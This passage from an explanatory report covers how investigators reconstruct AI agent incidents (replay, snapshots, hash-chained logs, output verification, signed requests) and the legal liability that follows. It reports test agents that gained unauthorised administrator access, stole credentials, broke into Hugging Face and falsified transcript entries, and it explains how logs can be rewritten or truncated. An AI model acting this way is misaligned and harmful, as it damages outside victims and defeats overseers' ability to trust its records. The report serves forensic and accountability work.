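Investigators can answer those questions by running the agent again. They restore a copy of the server as it was before the run, load the same model and harness, and give the agent the same instructions. If they also have the seed, matching hardware and batch-invariant software, they can try to repeat the run exactly. Getting the same three replies would be strong evidence that the saved ones are genuine.

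They then run the agent 200 times with new seeds, and it deletes the folder in 30 runs. The deletion was unusual for the agent, but not a freak event. When they rename the folder "invoices" and run the agent another 200 times, it deletes the folder in two runs, so the original name was probably a large part of the cause.

Re-running an agent cannot establish what happened in the original incident. If the company has no log and the agent deletes the folder in 15% of runs on the restored server, the company still cannot tell whether the agent or an employee deleted it originally. Re-running the agent also requires the old model, software and environment, and the company may no longer have all three.

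Investigators can combine the two methods, for example by using the model's saved replies with a new version of the deletion tool that blocks deletion of files without a backup. If the new tool blocks the saved request, it would have prevented this loss. It may still fail to prevent later losses, because an agent whose request is blocked may try another way.

### Systems that record and replay agents

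In *Chronicle*, a system by Chawla and Koul (2026), developers mark each point where an agent calls a model or a tool, and the system saves the input and output. During a replay, each marked point either returns its saved output or runs new code. Chawla and Koul call this combined method "cut-point replay".

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six recorded failures. In one, a trading agent received a request for about $1,000 of shares and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In all six cases, the test failed with the faulty tool and passed with the repaired one. Full playback gave identical results 20 times in a row. Recording added 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 KB per marked call.

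The identical results are unsurprising because the models in these tests were simulations with fixed replies. Replay should work equally well with a real model's saved replies, since it never calls the model. A more serious weakness is that Chronicle covers only the points that developers have marked. An unmarked call to a clock or a database runs live during replay and may return a different result.

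*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source system that saves 15 kinds of information about a run, including model calls, file changes and human approvals. In replays of ten test scenarios, none called a live model, but only two finished. The system had supplied the saved model replies but not the saved tool results, so the replayed agents tried to connect to real machines and got stuck.

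In a cyberattack investigation, a replay that supplies the model's saved replies but runs its commands for real may attack the victim again. NovaFabric can block commands according to how much harm they could do, and its "forensic" mode is the safest place to start because it runs nothing. *AgentReplay* (2026), a system for testing the speed of model servers, saves how long each tool took and imitates the delay without repeating the tool's effects.

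Saved tool results also keep a rerun closer to the original. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that agents rerun with live tools processed up to 4.98 times as much input as in the recorded run. With saved results and a restricted choice of tools, at least 95% of sessions stayed within 1.3 times the original.

But saved results only cover what the agent did in the original run. If the agent on the full server looked inside the folder this time, it would ask for a list of files that nobody had saved. Investigators would need a copy of the server to provide that list.

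Sandboxes can already make such copies, known as snapshots. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how long this takes. E2B, an existing sandbox, took about 1.07 seconds to save a snapshot and 0.42 seconds to restore one. DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the previous snapshot, and does so while the agent is waiting for the model. Saving took 10.83 milliseconds, and restoring took an average of 1.86 milliseconds.

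Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for agents that explore several approaches and backtrack. An investigator who wants to restart a run partway through also needs a snapshot of the agent's environment at that point. The snapshot has to capture files and memory at the same moment, because a restored program may otherwise rely on files that are no longer there. It doesn't capture anything outside the sandbox, and *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that effects on outside systems remain after a restore.

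Investigators also have to decide what counts as the same behaviour. Khatchadourian had Claude Sonnet 4 handle 50 data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. Comparing only the decisions can hide an important difference. In one case, the agent decided every time to quarantine a faulty trade record, but called the tool for alerting a human in only one of the three runs.

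### Hash chains

A record is useful as evidence only if nobody has changed it. A hash chain makes changes detectable by linking each entry to the one before. When the logging software adds entry number i, with contents eᵢ, it computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ eᵢ)

where H is a hash function, ‖ means joining the pieces end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' access to tools, uses this construction.

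In the example of the full server, entry 1 is the listing, entry 2 is the deletion and entry 3 is the final report. If somebody changes "old" to "logs" in entry 2, its hash no longer matches the stored h₂. If they also replace h₂, h₃ no longer matches, because the software computed it from the original h₂.

Anyone who can write to the whole log can hide a change to an entry by recomputing every hash from that entry onwards. They can also cut entries off the end. As *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks like the log of a shorter run. Keeping a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere else solves both problems, because a rewritten or shortened log will not match that copy.

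The copy of the log has to be out of the agent's reach. OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised administrator access to a server during their tests, and an agent with that kind of access could rewrite any log stored on the same machine. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that once an attacker fully controls the machine, nobody can trust entries written after that point. Copies stored elsewhere still protect the earlier entries, so operators should copy the log often.

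If the dispute is with the operator, the copy must also be out of the operator's reach. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an operator who runs the log and its safeguards still has to be trusted. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore publish their hashes on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party can rewrite. To save money, they group entries into batches of 100 and combine the hashes in pairs until one is left to publish. An auditor who has one entry and seven other hashes can confirm that the entry belonged to the batch.

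The estimated cost is $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. A timestamping service or a log run by another organisation can do the same job, provided both sides in a dispute trust whoever runs it.

### Entries that were false when written

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, an open-source coding agent. They added a hash chain to aider's record, then made the harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

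Records can also mislead without anyone intending to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected them and prompted the model to send one, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, though the records contained nothing false and gave no sign of a gap.

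NovaFabric had larger gaps. An early version recorded no network calls, file changes or human approvals in any run, and gave no error. In a later large-scale test, its server reported success for 41,774 uploads but wrote nothing to its database. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found these faults by comparing the records with a list of what each run should have produced, a check worth making for any operator. Even after repairs, the records contained on average only 65% of the expected kinds of evidence, partly because NovaFabric does not yet capture programs run from the command line, which may be the most important events to record when an agent breaks into computers.

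Careful reading does little to expose such problems. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, one of the better AI readers flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

A second record works much better if the harness does not control it. Dai and colleagues logged every message between the harness and the model, and every program started and file changed on the machine. They then compared this log with the harness's own record, counting entries missing from the harness's record as omissions and entries found only there as inventions or alterations. In 84 runs with a model they had not used before, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. In the unaltered records, it reported only SWE-agent's genuine omissions.

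The log of programs was necessary because a harness can give the model false information too. In one test, a harness changed a failed software test into a pass before either the model or the record received the result. The messages were all consistent with each other, but the operating system had recorded that the test program failed. This exposed the change in all 11 cases in which the software test had failed. A log of this kind might also have exposed some of the entries that OpenAI's agents falsified in their transcripts.

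These tests used coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, on machines that could reach the outside world only through the logging software. An agent that broke out by another route, as OpenAI's did, could act without appearing in either record.

The operator controls the second log, so Dai and colleagues also had to rule out false entries by the operator. The model's provider had kept its own copies of all 708 calls in the 84 runs, and these matched the log exactly. This check is a strong safeguard when the operator rents its model from another company, but it would not have helped with OpenAI's tests, because OpenAI was both operator and provider.

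### Checking which model produced a reply

An investigator may also want to know whether a saved reply came from the model named in the record. The simplest check is to run the model again and compare the text. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that an accurate record can fail this check if the rerun uses a different type of GPU.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, propose a check that tolerates small differences. It relies on a common way of sampling, in which the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. The total for token i is

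sᵢ = zᵢ + T·gᵢ

where zᵢ is the model's score, T the temperature and gᵢ a random number determined by the seed. A verifier with the model, prompt and seed can recompute these totals for each position in the saved reply. The verifier then measures how far the recorded token falls below the highest total.

For example, suppose that T is 1 and the scores for "delete" and "list" are 2.0 and 1.5. If the seed gives random numbers of 0.1 and 0.9, the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the model picks "list". On another GPU, the scores might be 2.01 and 1.49, but "list" would still have the higher total, 2.39 to 2.11. If the record has "delete" at this position, its total is 0.28 below that of "list", a much larger gap than rounding explains.

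The verifier does this for the whole reply, always using the recorded text up to that point, so one mismatch does not make later tokens diverge. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a copy compressed to four bits per number. Smaller changes, such as raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, were harder to detect when the two sides used different GPUs.

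This check would catch an operator who edited a saved reply by hand, but not one who substituted a false prompt, ran the real model on it and saved the result. An operator who could choose the seed afterwards might also try thousands of seeds until one produced a convenient reply. To rule out both, someone other than the operator needs a copy of the prompt and seed from the time of the run.

The verifier also needs the model itself. Anyone can check a reply from a downloadable model, but for a commercial model the developer has to run the check or give an inspector access. Other methods need less access but have their own weaknesses:

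- Statistical tests compare many replies from a service with replies from a trusted copy of the model. They work without the provider's help, but they test how the service behaves now, not whether it wrote a particular reply last month.
- Fingerprints are short summaries of a model's internal values, which the provider sends with each reply. They can reveal a compressed model within two tokens. However, a provider could write any text it liked, run the model over it and produce a matching fingerprint.
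- Zero-knowledge proofs let a provider prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the model. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes per token for a small model, which is far too slow for an agent that writes thousands of tokens an hour.

Even a perfect check identifies only the model, not the operator.

### Credentials, identifiers and signed requests

A simple way to tell agents apart is to give each one its own credentials. OpenAI's test agents shared a password for Artifactory; with separate passwords, they would have been distinguishable in the server's log. But separate credentials do not identify an agent that uses stolen ones, and OpenAI's agents stole many. *aiAuthZ* makes theft harder by keeping keys off the agent's machine. A separate service decides whether to allow each tool call and records the decision.

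A separate service can also provide independent evidence of human approval. Zhao gives an invented example in which a law firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one email in a chat window, and the mail server's log shows that it was sent. But the authorisation server, which issues permission for each recipient and attachment, has no record of permission for that email. If its log is complete, the firm's claim is false. An auditor with only the agent's log might have accepted the chat confirmation as approval. For another email, the authorisation server's log for that hour has been lost, so nobody can tell whether permission was issued.

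The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on common practices in this area. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposed a project on identifying agents and controlling their access. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

These measures help inside an organisation, but an outside website that receives a request from an agent needs another way to recognise the agent. The agent could include an identifier, such as a name or number, but any program can copy that. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes signing web requests instead. An operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. The agent's software signs each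 request with the private key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the request. According to the draft, it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can abandon one address and set up another. Someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse it until it expires, and the draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. In its minimal form, the signature covers only the website's name, so it would be valid for any other request to the same site.

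Signing is voluntary, and Meunier and Major designed it for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a hijacked machine and public relays, and nothing would have made them sign their requests. Signatures might have helped more in Anthropic's incidents. If the test network had signed all outgoing web requests, the victims' logs could have contained an address leading to Anthropic or its contractor.

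Most of the methods in this section depend on the operator choosing to log an agent's actions, save seeds and snapshots, issue separate credentials and sign requests. Victims can rely on their own logs, credentials they issued themselves and, if the attacker used a commercial model, the provider's account records.

### What records cost

Recording hardly slows an agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a typical delay of 48 microseconds per event, while a model call usually takes seconds. Seyedkazemi Ardebili could not distinguish NovaFabric's effect on speed from normal variation between runs.

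Text also takes little space to store. NovaFabric's records averaged 76 KB per run. At that size, the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched would total about 37 terabytes, which fits on a few large disks. Transcripts can be much longer, and some in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions of tokens. An independent second log roughly doubles the storage. Dai and colleagues needed at least 1.08 times the size of the original records, and 2.78 times in the form they used.

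Snapshots take far more space. Dong and colleagues found that, on average, 12.2% of a program's memory changed at each step. For a program that uses 1 GB, saving those changes over 200 steps would take about 24 GB. An operator might therefore save the environment only at the start of a run and before risky actions. Exact re-execution also needs either slower batch-invariant software or a record of every batch size.

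Keeping the model for re-execution can be a risk. OpenAI's prototype is evidence of how the attack happened, but it has also broken into another company. Locking it away instead of deleting it allows later experiments but requires someone to guard it.

Logs create privacy problems because they copy whatever the agent handled, including customers' messages, medical details and passwords. Software can remove some of this data. After repairs, NovaFabric's filter removed all 14 types of credential that its author had planted and left nine harmless lookalikes alone. An earlier version had wrongly removed three of them. The filter can only find formats that its rules cover, and in one scenario it missed a planted token in all ten runs.

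Removing too much from logs can destroy evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations partly by comparing stolen credentials, which they could not have done if both had deleted them from their logs. NovaFabric can replace a secret with its hash instead of deleting it. Two companies that used the same hash function could then find a match without revealing the credential. Hashing is safe for long random keys, but not for short passwords, because someone could hash millions of likely passwords and look for a match.

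Deleting old logs protects privacy but limits how far back an investigation can go. *aiAuthZ* erases the contents of entries after a set period and keeps their hashes, so the chain still passes verification. An investigator could confirm that an entry had existed but not read its contents. Anthropic discovered one of its incidents about seven months after it happened, and would probably never have known about it if it had erased its transcripts after six months.

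Companies also worry about trade secrets, because transcripts can reveal system prompts, internal code and reasoning that they don't want competitors to copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so a company can show an auditor three events out of a thousand and keep the rest hidden. This works as long as the company cooperates, but if a court orders it to hand over the key for a whole batch, the auditor can read every event in it. An auditor who sees only events the company selected may also miss important ones.

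A thief could use a log containing passwords and working attack commands to repeat the attack. Other agents may use it too. The search for Hugging Face credentials, for example, began with a dataset of another model's attempts. Developers who test agents therefore need to keep transcripts where later agents can neither read nor change them.

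## Who is legally responsible for an action nobody intended

OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. That settled who had been running the agents, but not whether OpenAI had broken the law or owed anyone money. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but said his own company would not sue for the time being, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*

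The New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September 2026. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". The legal question is whether a company is legally responsible for a break-in that none of its staff ordered.

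### Intent under the main US hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or beyond one's authorisation, and obtain information from it. The Act covers almost any computer connected to the internet. A victim can also sue under it if the intrusion caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year.

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without permission and took information. Legal responsibility is difficult to assign because intention has to belong to a person or a company. Alston & Bird divide the problem into three cases.

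Responsibility is simplest to assign when a user orders an agent to hack somebody, because the user intends the break-in and the agent is the instrument. A user who tells an agent to break into a bank has the necessary intent even if nobody could predict whether it would guess a password or exploit a software flaw. The people behind the 2025 espionage campaign are an example. In June 2026, an executive order directed the US Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled intrusions under existing laws, without changing what those laws prohibit.

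Responsibility is harder to assign when the user gives the agent a vague goal. In Australia, a user asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). In a similar US case, Alston & Bird would expect the court to ask whether the hacking was so foreseeable that assigning the task amounted to knowingly taking part. That test would favor prosecutors, because foreseeability is normally used to judge carelessness, not intent. Foreseeability is more useful as evidence of intent, since someone who had already watched the agent hack one booking system could hardly claim to be surprised if it did so again when asked to get him into another full class.

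The hardest case is an agent that goes beyond a legitimate task in a way neither its developer nor its operator anticipated. Alston & Bird think intent would be difficult to prove unless the operator had ignored warnings, switched off safety controls or knowingly given the agent too much access. The Hugging Face attack only partly fits this case, because OpenAI had received warnings and was testing without its usual safeguards. Even so, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He told reporters that the company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as going ahead despite being substantially certain that the crime would occur. That is a stricter standard than the usual meaning of recklessness, which is ignoring a serious risk.

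Non-determinism makes the "substantially certain" test hard to apply. Suppose an operator knows that one run in 20,000 breaks into an outsider's system, and launches 100,000 runs. It should expect about five break-ins, and if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99%, though the operator cannot know which run will cause it. A prosecutor could call that substantial certainty. The defence could reply that a car maker is just as sure that some of its cars will kill people, but does not intend the deaths. As of July 2026, according to Alston & Bird, no court had considered criminal liability under the CFAA for autonomous hacking.

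### Wilful blindness

Defendants can sometimes be held liable even if they deliberately avoided knowing a fact. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court treated this wilful blindness as knowledge. It held that a defendant is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it.

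A company would probably meet both conditions if it suspected its agents were entering other people's systems and switched off logging so that nobody could confirm it. Foolishly never thinking to check would not meet either condition.

*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The public evidence supports carelessness better than either. OpenAI's responders looked into the June alert before making the bad decision to let the test continue. LASST would need evidence such as an internal message showing that somebody thought the agents were probably attacking outsiders and chose not to check. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the incident, so such a message, if one exists,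 may come out.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important US ruling so far on agents and hacking law came in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an optional agent that can find and buy things for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site. Perplexity carried on, and Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's similar law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). In March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues.

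On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that "whoever" in the CFAA refers to people and organisations. The agent was "a tool, not a person", so some person must have used it to access Amazon's computers. The agent took screenshots on the user's computer, sent them to Perplexity's servers and received instructions on where to click, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

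The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an agent to shop.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling. A software trade group supported the request, arguing that the ruling left "profound uncertainty" about when operators answer for their agents, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The ruling therefore stands, but it held only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and it sent the case back to the district court.

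This helps OpenAI much less than it might seem to. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) advises that a court may treat an agent differently if it contacts another company's servers without going through a user's device. OpenAI's agents routed the attack through a hijacked machine, but they were not acting for its owner or for any customer. OpenAI had trained the models, set the tasks and started the runs itself, so a court would have no user to assign the access to.

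But the ruling could hurt LASST in another way. According to Lotz, its complaint alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission. METR read the transcripts and found that the agents mostly recognised they were exceeding their task, which supports the allegation as a description of the agents. But if an agent is only a tool, its knowledge is not a person's knowledge, and LASST has to show what people at OpenAI knew. The CDAFA also covers someone who knowingly *causes* a computer to be accessed. The Ninth Circuit read that law as focusing on a person too, but California courts are not bound by a federal court's reading of state law.

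Commenting on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon, after Perplexity's victory, could now sue Perplexity's users instead. He also expects courts to examine how much a provider does for its users, and to hold the provider responsible above a threshold that no one has yet defined.

### What a victim has to prove in a civil case

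The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law under which people seek compensation for harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, says OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but the law treats an agent very differently, "at least for now". Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer was not careless. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that this rule does not simply extend to agents, because it applies only if the employee has committed a tort, and an agent with no legal duties cannot commit one.

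Legislators could close the gap by giving agents duties. Courts might close it by inferring intent from conduct. The law firm Jones Walker describes a similar argument by Gervais and Nay, who note that courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, doubts that courts are ready to find a guilty state of mind in anything that isn't human.

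Without such a change, a victim has three main routes.

| Route | Foreseeability | Causation | Care taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A reasonable company would have foreseen this general kind of harm | Reasonable care would probably have prevented it | The defendant took less care than it should have |
| Product liability | The product's risk was usually foreseeable when the company sold it | The bad design or missing warning led to the harm | A safer design was practical, or the warning was inadequate |
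| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The harm was of the kind that makes the activity dangerous | The activity caused the harm | Irrelevant, because careful defendants are liable too |

Negligence is the most likely basis for liability. Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would have to show that the company was at fault in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while the industry is still working out what reasonable safety practice is. He thinks negligence law can still push companies to take more care, as it has in computer security.

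Product liability suits cases where a company sells an agent that then causes damage. The law firm Shumaker expects claims that vendors designed their agents without adequate guardrails or failed to warn about known weaknesses. Twelve product liability cases against OpenAI are already proceeding together in California, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), but they concern psychological harm from ChatGPT. The theory fits the Hugging Face attack poorly because OpenAI never sold the prototype that did most of the damage, and the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in the tests lacked safeguards that customers get.

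American courts have traditionally applied strict liability to activities such as blasting, which are dangerous even when people are careful. Weil has argued in earlier academic work that training and deploying advanced AI should count as such an activity. Tokson says some people would hold a company strictly liable whenever its agent breaks out and causes damage, while others would first ask whether the accident was avoidable. He thinks most of the law on this question has yet to be written.

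The case for strict liability is stronger for agents than for most software. As the evidence on testing shows, nobody can yet confirm a very low failure rate, so some harm will occur even when a developer takes every precaution a court could reasonably require. Strict liability moves that loss from the victim, who would bear it under negligence, to the developer, who then has a reason to run fewer dangerous tests as well as to run them more carefully. It also makes useful work more expensive, including the safety tests in which these attacks happened.

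### Unpredictability as an excuse and as a warning

A defendant in a negligence case will want to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. This is true of the details of the Hugging Face attack. No reasonable engineer would have predicted its route, victim or motive.

Negligence usually requires only that the general type of harm was foreseeable, even if the way it came about was not. A company that gives agents hacking tasks and removes their safeguards can foresee that one might hack something outside the test. Developers also know that agents vary from run to run, so good behaviour in one run does not guarantee good behaviour in the next. Because of this variation, they cannot be expected to predict a particular action, but they have reason to limit the harm any action can do.

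Ten thousand test runs without a failure are good evidence that a developer took care. By the rule of three, they are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million runs. A developer that then sells a million runs cannot use those tests to argue that a failure was unforeseeable.

Judge Learned Hand expressed the duty to take precautions as a formula in 1947, and American courts still sometimes use it. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

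B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Take the operator that launches 100,000 runs a year, with five expected break-ins, and suppose that each costs its victim $200,000. The expected loss is $1 million a year. A better sandbox that would stop 90% of the break-ins saves $900,000, so if it costs $300,000, the operator should have bought it. The calculation uses only the rate. It works equally well whether or not anyone can explain why the agent breaks out or say which run will do it.

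Real operators rarely know the rate, which gives them a better argument than unpredictability does. Before the summer of 2026, a company could honestly have put the chance of such an attack near zero. Calo thinks OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent but later defendants will not be able to. Proving that somebody could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", he said.

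Courts judge foreseeability by what people could have known at the time, so the dates matter. Claude had broken into an outside organisation's systems by April, about three months before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. AISI's agents attacked the GitHub project between 25 and 28 July, in tests with internet access deliberately switched on. By then, an American company in AISI's position would have struggled to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. OpenAI's position is weaker than Calo's remark suggests, because its records showed agents using leaked credentials on Hugging Face in May. Constantin reports that LASST's complaint also cites a May attack on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages.

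PYMNTS, a business news site, reports a law firm's warning that what counts as reasonable care today may look like negligence once industry standards become established. A future claimant could, for example, cite Anthropic's new rules for outside testers, such as checking a sandbox's isolation before every test, as the standard.

Non-determinism also helps defendants on causation. The victim has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm, and a defendant can reply that the agent might have found another way in. Running the agent many times with and without the precaution could test this. If the precaution would have more than halved the rate of attacks, the probability that its absence caused a given attack is above 50%. But the victim usually can't run the experiment, because the defendant has the model and the transcripts. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler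 points out that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, the party that caused the harm held the main evidence and examined it only after something else prompted it to. Who bears the burden of proof therefore matters a great deal.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. The law applies to defendants who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so neither the developer of an agent nor a business that rents it can make this argument.

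The law does not create a new claim, reduce what the plaintiff has to prove or affect criminal cases, and it still lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other parties. Under this law, OpenAI could not argue that it is not responsible because its agents acted on their own, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have expected what they did. Much of the same evidence about unpredictability would support either argument, so judges will have to decide which one a defendant is really making.

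LASST's complaint relies on AB 316, but LASST could lose before the court considers that law. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST was not hacked, but it says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. The court may not accept that as a sufficient loss.

### The European Union's approach

The EU has done more to help claimants who cannot explain how a product works. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

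Suppose someone buys an agent to tidy a laptop and it deletes the family photographs. The owner sues for the cost of recovering them. If the facts make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes that the agent was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the agent did not meet mandatory safety requirements, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

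The manufacturer might hand over ten thousand pages that the owner cannot interpret. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the owner only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court presumes it unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The presumption shifts the burden of explaining the agent to the company that built it, which is sensible because the company has the model and can rerun it.

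Manufacturers keep a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence. Makers of agents should find it hard to use. The test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether the manufacturer could have predicted a particular run, and agents are widely known to do unexpected things.

Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive, because only individuals can. They can claim for injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. The directive also covers only products that somebody has put on the market, which excludes a research prototype. A company whose servers an agent has hacked must rely on each country's ordinary liability law.

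### When responsibility depends on explaining the agent

Criminal liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) depends on what the operator ordered, expected or avoided finding out. A prosecutor can learn this from prompts, emails and alerts without knowing why the model chose a command. The reasons for the agent's actions would become central only if courts or legislators started treating an agent like an employee, because they would then have to decide whether its conduct was wrongful.

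Strict liability requires the least explanation, because the plaintiff only has to show that the defendant's agent did the damage. Negligence often requires little more. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the car's data. The same reasoning could apply to an agent found inside a stranger's database. The inference is weaker when the agent's action might be legitimate, such as logging in with a password that someone gave it.

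Explaining why an agent acted as it did matters most when several defendants blame one another. Suppose a business rents a model from one company, runs it in another company's harness and tells it not to stop until it has finished, and the agent then wipes a supplier's server. The supplier may be able to show that somebody was careless, but to divide the damages, a court would want to know whether the model tended to delete things, the harness had dropped a warning or the instruction had led the agent to go too far. The Hugging Face case avoids this problem because OpenAI filled nearly every role, but most businesses that use agents rent the model from someone else.

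## Laws and proposals on logging, incident reporting and review before release

Courts decide who pays after an attack, but lawmakers can act earlier by requiring companies to keep records, report incidents and let outsiders examine their models. The EU and several American states have begun to do this. Most of their rules cover AI that a company puts on the market, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested internally.

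### Logs and incident reports for high-risk systems

The most detailed logging rules in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job or loan applicants, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must design it to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider and the business that uses the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

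The Act requires logs that help people notice risks and monitor the system, but it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match and the people who checked the result. A company that sells a recruitment agent can choose much more freely what to log, and could probably comply without saving a random seed or a copy of the agent's environment. Keeping logs for only six months would also not have been long enough for anyone to catch Anthropic's January intrusion.

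These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case.

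Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them and within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. This duty probably won't apply to any system before December 2027, because the new regulation postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, though not the duty itself. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

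Even without the delay, these rules would not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's test agents were not being put to uses the rules cover, such as screening job applicants or controlling a medical device, and OpenAI had not put the prototype on the market.

### Duties of companies that build general-purpose models

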